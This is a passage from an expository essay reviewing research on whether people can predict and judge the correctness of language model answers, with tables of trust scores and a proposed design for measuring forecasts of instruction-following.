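The first term rewards trust in right answers and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. The weight α sets how much the second matters. A person with these priorities should use the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% if α is 1 and 99% if α is 99. These are the average scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for four of the models:

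| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 came first of the eight at the 50% threshold and last at 99%, probably because a capable model usually gets the first question right, which raises people's confidence in its other answers, including the wrong ones. In one case, people saw Llama-2 correctly track three football players as they swapped positions. They became more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question correctly, but it got that one wrong.

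The reversal is small, however. Alpaca's and GPT-4's scores differ by about 0.01 and are based on 500 sampled pairs. At the 99% threshold, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about questions the model got wrong. It implies that they gave those questions a little over a 60% chance of success for both models. Someone who insisted on 99% confidence would not use a model for a question they rated at 60%. The study is therefore better evidence that people couldn't tell which questions a model would fail than that stronger models made this worse.

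A smaller experiment in the same study is more relevant to the reader's forecast, which assumes that an assistant will behave like a person. Participants saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, then predicted other answers from the same source. Their predictions were better calibrated for people than for models. But the experiment covered only two kinds of question, and 15 people supplied all the human answers.

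### Whether models fail where people expect

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and science questions. Participants estimated the share of people who would fail each item, and the paper used these estimates to rate the item's difficulty from 0 to 100.

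These expectations were a useful guide, since models generally did worse as difficulty rose. But at almost every level of difficulty, users could not rely on a model not to fail. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear gain on easy ones. Its near-perfect results on the easier science questions were the main exception.

One group of tasks resembles ordinary office requests. One prompt supplies a conference agenda and asks the model to cut 15 minutes from each keynote and move the later sessions forward. GPT and LLaMA models failed even some of the easiest tasks in this group.

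The newer models also declined fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers instead. In a second experiment, people often accepted these as correct. They caught errors reliably only in easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. The three-sentence email is probably as simple to check.

Failures on easy tasks have become much rarer since then, judging by the best models' single-try scores on Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues designed to be easy for people.

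People seem to expect models to struggle with the same tasks people do, even when they don't. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) used 414 school mathematics problems on which GPT-3.5's success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder ones. Their forecasts for the model fell with difficulty about half as steeply as their forecasts for another person, so they allowed for some difference between models and people, but not enough. Human difficulty did predict the models' errors in the study by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, perhaps because its tasks ranged much more widely in difficulty, up to sums with 100 digits.

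Presentation also affected when people used the AI. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants spent 60 rounds assigning problems to people or to an AI. People were better at the easy problems and the AI at the hard ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up using it for both kinds, compared with 15% when it was presented as a neutral "black box".

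The same researchers examined misread requests, using real conversations with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They compared pairs of answers that parents had rated equally useless. In their example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. One answer explains where in the car to install the seat, and the other recommends baby food. Among participants who saw the more understandable kind of mistake, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger kind. An odd misreading therefore reduces trust in an assistant more than an ordinary one does, although the chatbot answered most questions well.

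### Trust in an answer already given

Besides forecasting a response, users have to decide whether to trust it once they receive it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They compared these ratings with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study (UC Irvine, 2025).

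The models' confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. People's ratings were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, not far above guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low-confidence answer, people were less overconfident and better at spotting wrong answers.

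People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but the choice of questions probably exaggerates the overestimate. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only about half right. Someone used to better answers would look overconfident in the models on such a set.

Seeing a model's explanation may make people more confident in predicting its next answer without making them much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and had them predict its answer to a variant. They were right 61.4% of the time without its explanation and 63.4% with it, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain in accuracy, 14 predictions in 700, could easily be chance. Without an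 explanation, people were right 82% of the time when the variant only changed a word such as "all" to "some", but only 36% of the time, worse than guessing at random, when it changed an assumption in the question.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used models, including the much newer Claude Opus 4.8, as the forecasters and found that the original models' explanations didn't help them. Training models to explain themselves better helped weak forecasters but misled strong ones. So an assistant's explanation of its behavior is poor evidence of what it will do with the next request.

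### The missing measurement

There seems to be no published study in which people forecast whether a model will follow an instruction and researchers then check whether it does. Benchmarks measure whether models follow instructions but don't include people's forecasts, and the forecasts in the studies above are mostly about exam answers.

An online game comes fairly close. Carlini (2023), in *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, asked players for the probability that GPT-4 would handle each of 28 tasks correctly, such as choosing the best move in chess. The score for each task is the log-loss,

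−ln q,

where q is the probability the player gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and a player who always answers 50% scores 0.69. On a results page that Carlini published, the average player did worse than that on 26 of the 28 tasks, with an overall average of about 1.40.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes the same players as marginally better than chance. Both descriptions can be true, because log-loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Someone who gives 99% to a success that doesn't happen gets a log-loss of 4.6 on that task. The players were mostly overconfident, and they may also have faced unusually hard questions, since Carlini was looking for ones with surprising results.

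*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) compares people's forecasts with outcomes, but for time saved rather than correctness. People expected AI help to save them about 68 seconds on a task, more than it saved the people who did the tasks. A test of instruction following could also compare forecasts with outcomes.

### How to test the reader's forecast

The test would need real requests from the people who made them, and four records for each:

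- **The forecast.** Before seeing a response, a reader states the probability that the assistant will do what the request's author wanted.
- **The outcome.** The assistant answers several times, and the author decides whether each response is acceptable. A checker grades the stated constraints separately, which would show how often literal and intended compliance differ.
- **A forecast for a person.** The reader also predicts whether a competent colleague would succeed.
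- **A person's response.** Some of the requests go to people as well. Otherwise the test would measure trust in AI but not whether the assistant does what a reasonable person would do.

Readers should have a reason to forecast honestly. Raux (2023), in *Human learning about AI performance*, planned to pay participants by a binarized scoring rule, in which a forecast closer to the outcome gives a better chance of winning a fixed prize.

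Researchers could then group similar forecasts and calculate the calibration error that Steyvers and colleagues used:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of forecasts in the group) × |average forecast − success rate|.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing which requests will fail, so good calibration is not enough. The table below compares four invented forecasters for an assistant that succeeds on 90 of 100 requests. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. The last column is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better.

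| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always expects success | 100% for all | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| Knows only the success rate | 90% for all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| Ordinary reader | 95% for 80 requests (78 succeed), 70% for 20 (12 succeed) | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.070 |
| Knows the model's habits | 98% for 88 requests (87 succeed), 30% for 12 (3 succeed) | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.033 |

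The second forecaster knows the right average for these requests, which a perfect benchmark could provide. The ordinary reader is slightly less well calibrated but more useful, because she has some idea of which requests will fail. If real readers predicted no better than the second forecaster, imagining what a reasonable person would do would add nothing to knowing the average. If people who knew the model's habits predicted much better than ordinary readers, the assistant would be predictable, but not by the intentional stance alone.

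Three other forecasters would be worth including. The first is the formula from Harada and colleagues, which uses only the number of constraints. The second is the assistant itself. The models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) were all overconfident about their own success on 1,140 coding tasks, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. The third is Smolin and Wilder's method, which predicts a model's decisions from beliefs inferred from its other answers. When they tried it on a subject it had not been fitted to, it lost much more accuracy for weaker models than for stronger ones. It would need adapting, because following an instruction is not the kind of decision they studied.

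The main practical difficulty is that good assistants rarely fail on simple requests. At a 96% success rate, 500 requests would produce only about 20 failures, too few to measure discrimination precisely. Researchers could add harder requests, but they would have to weight the results by how often people make such requests. Without that weighting, readers with sensible expectations of everyday use would look overconfident.
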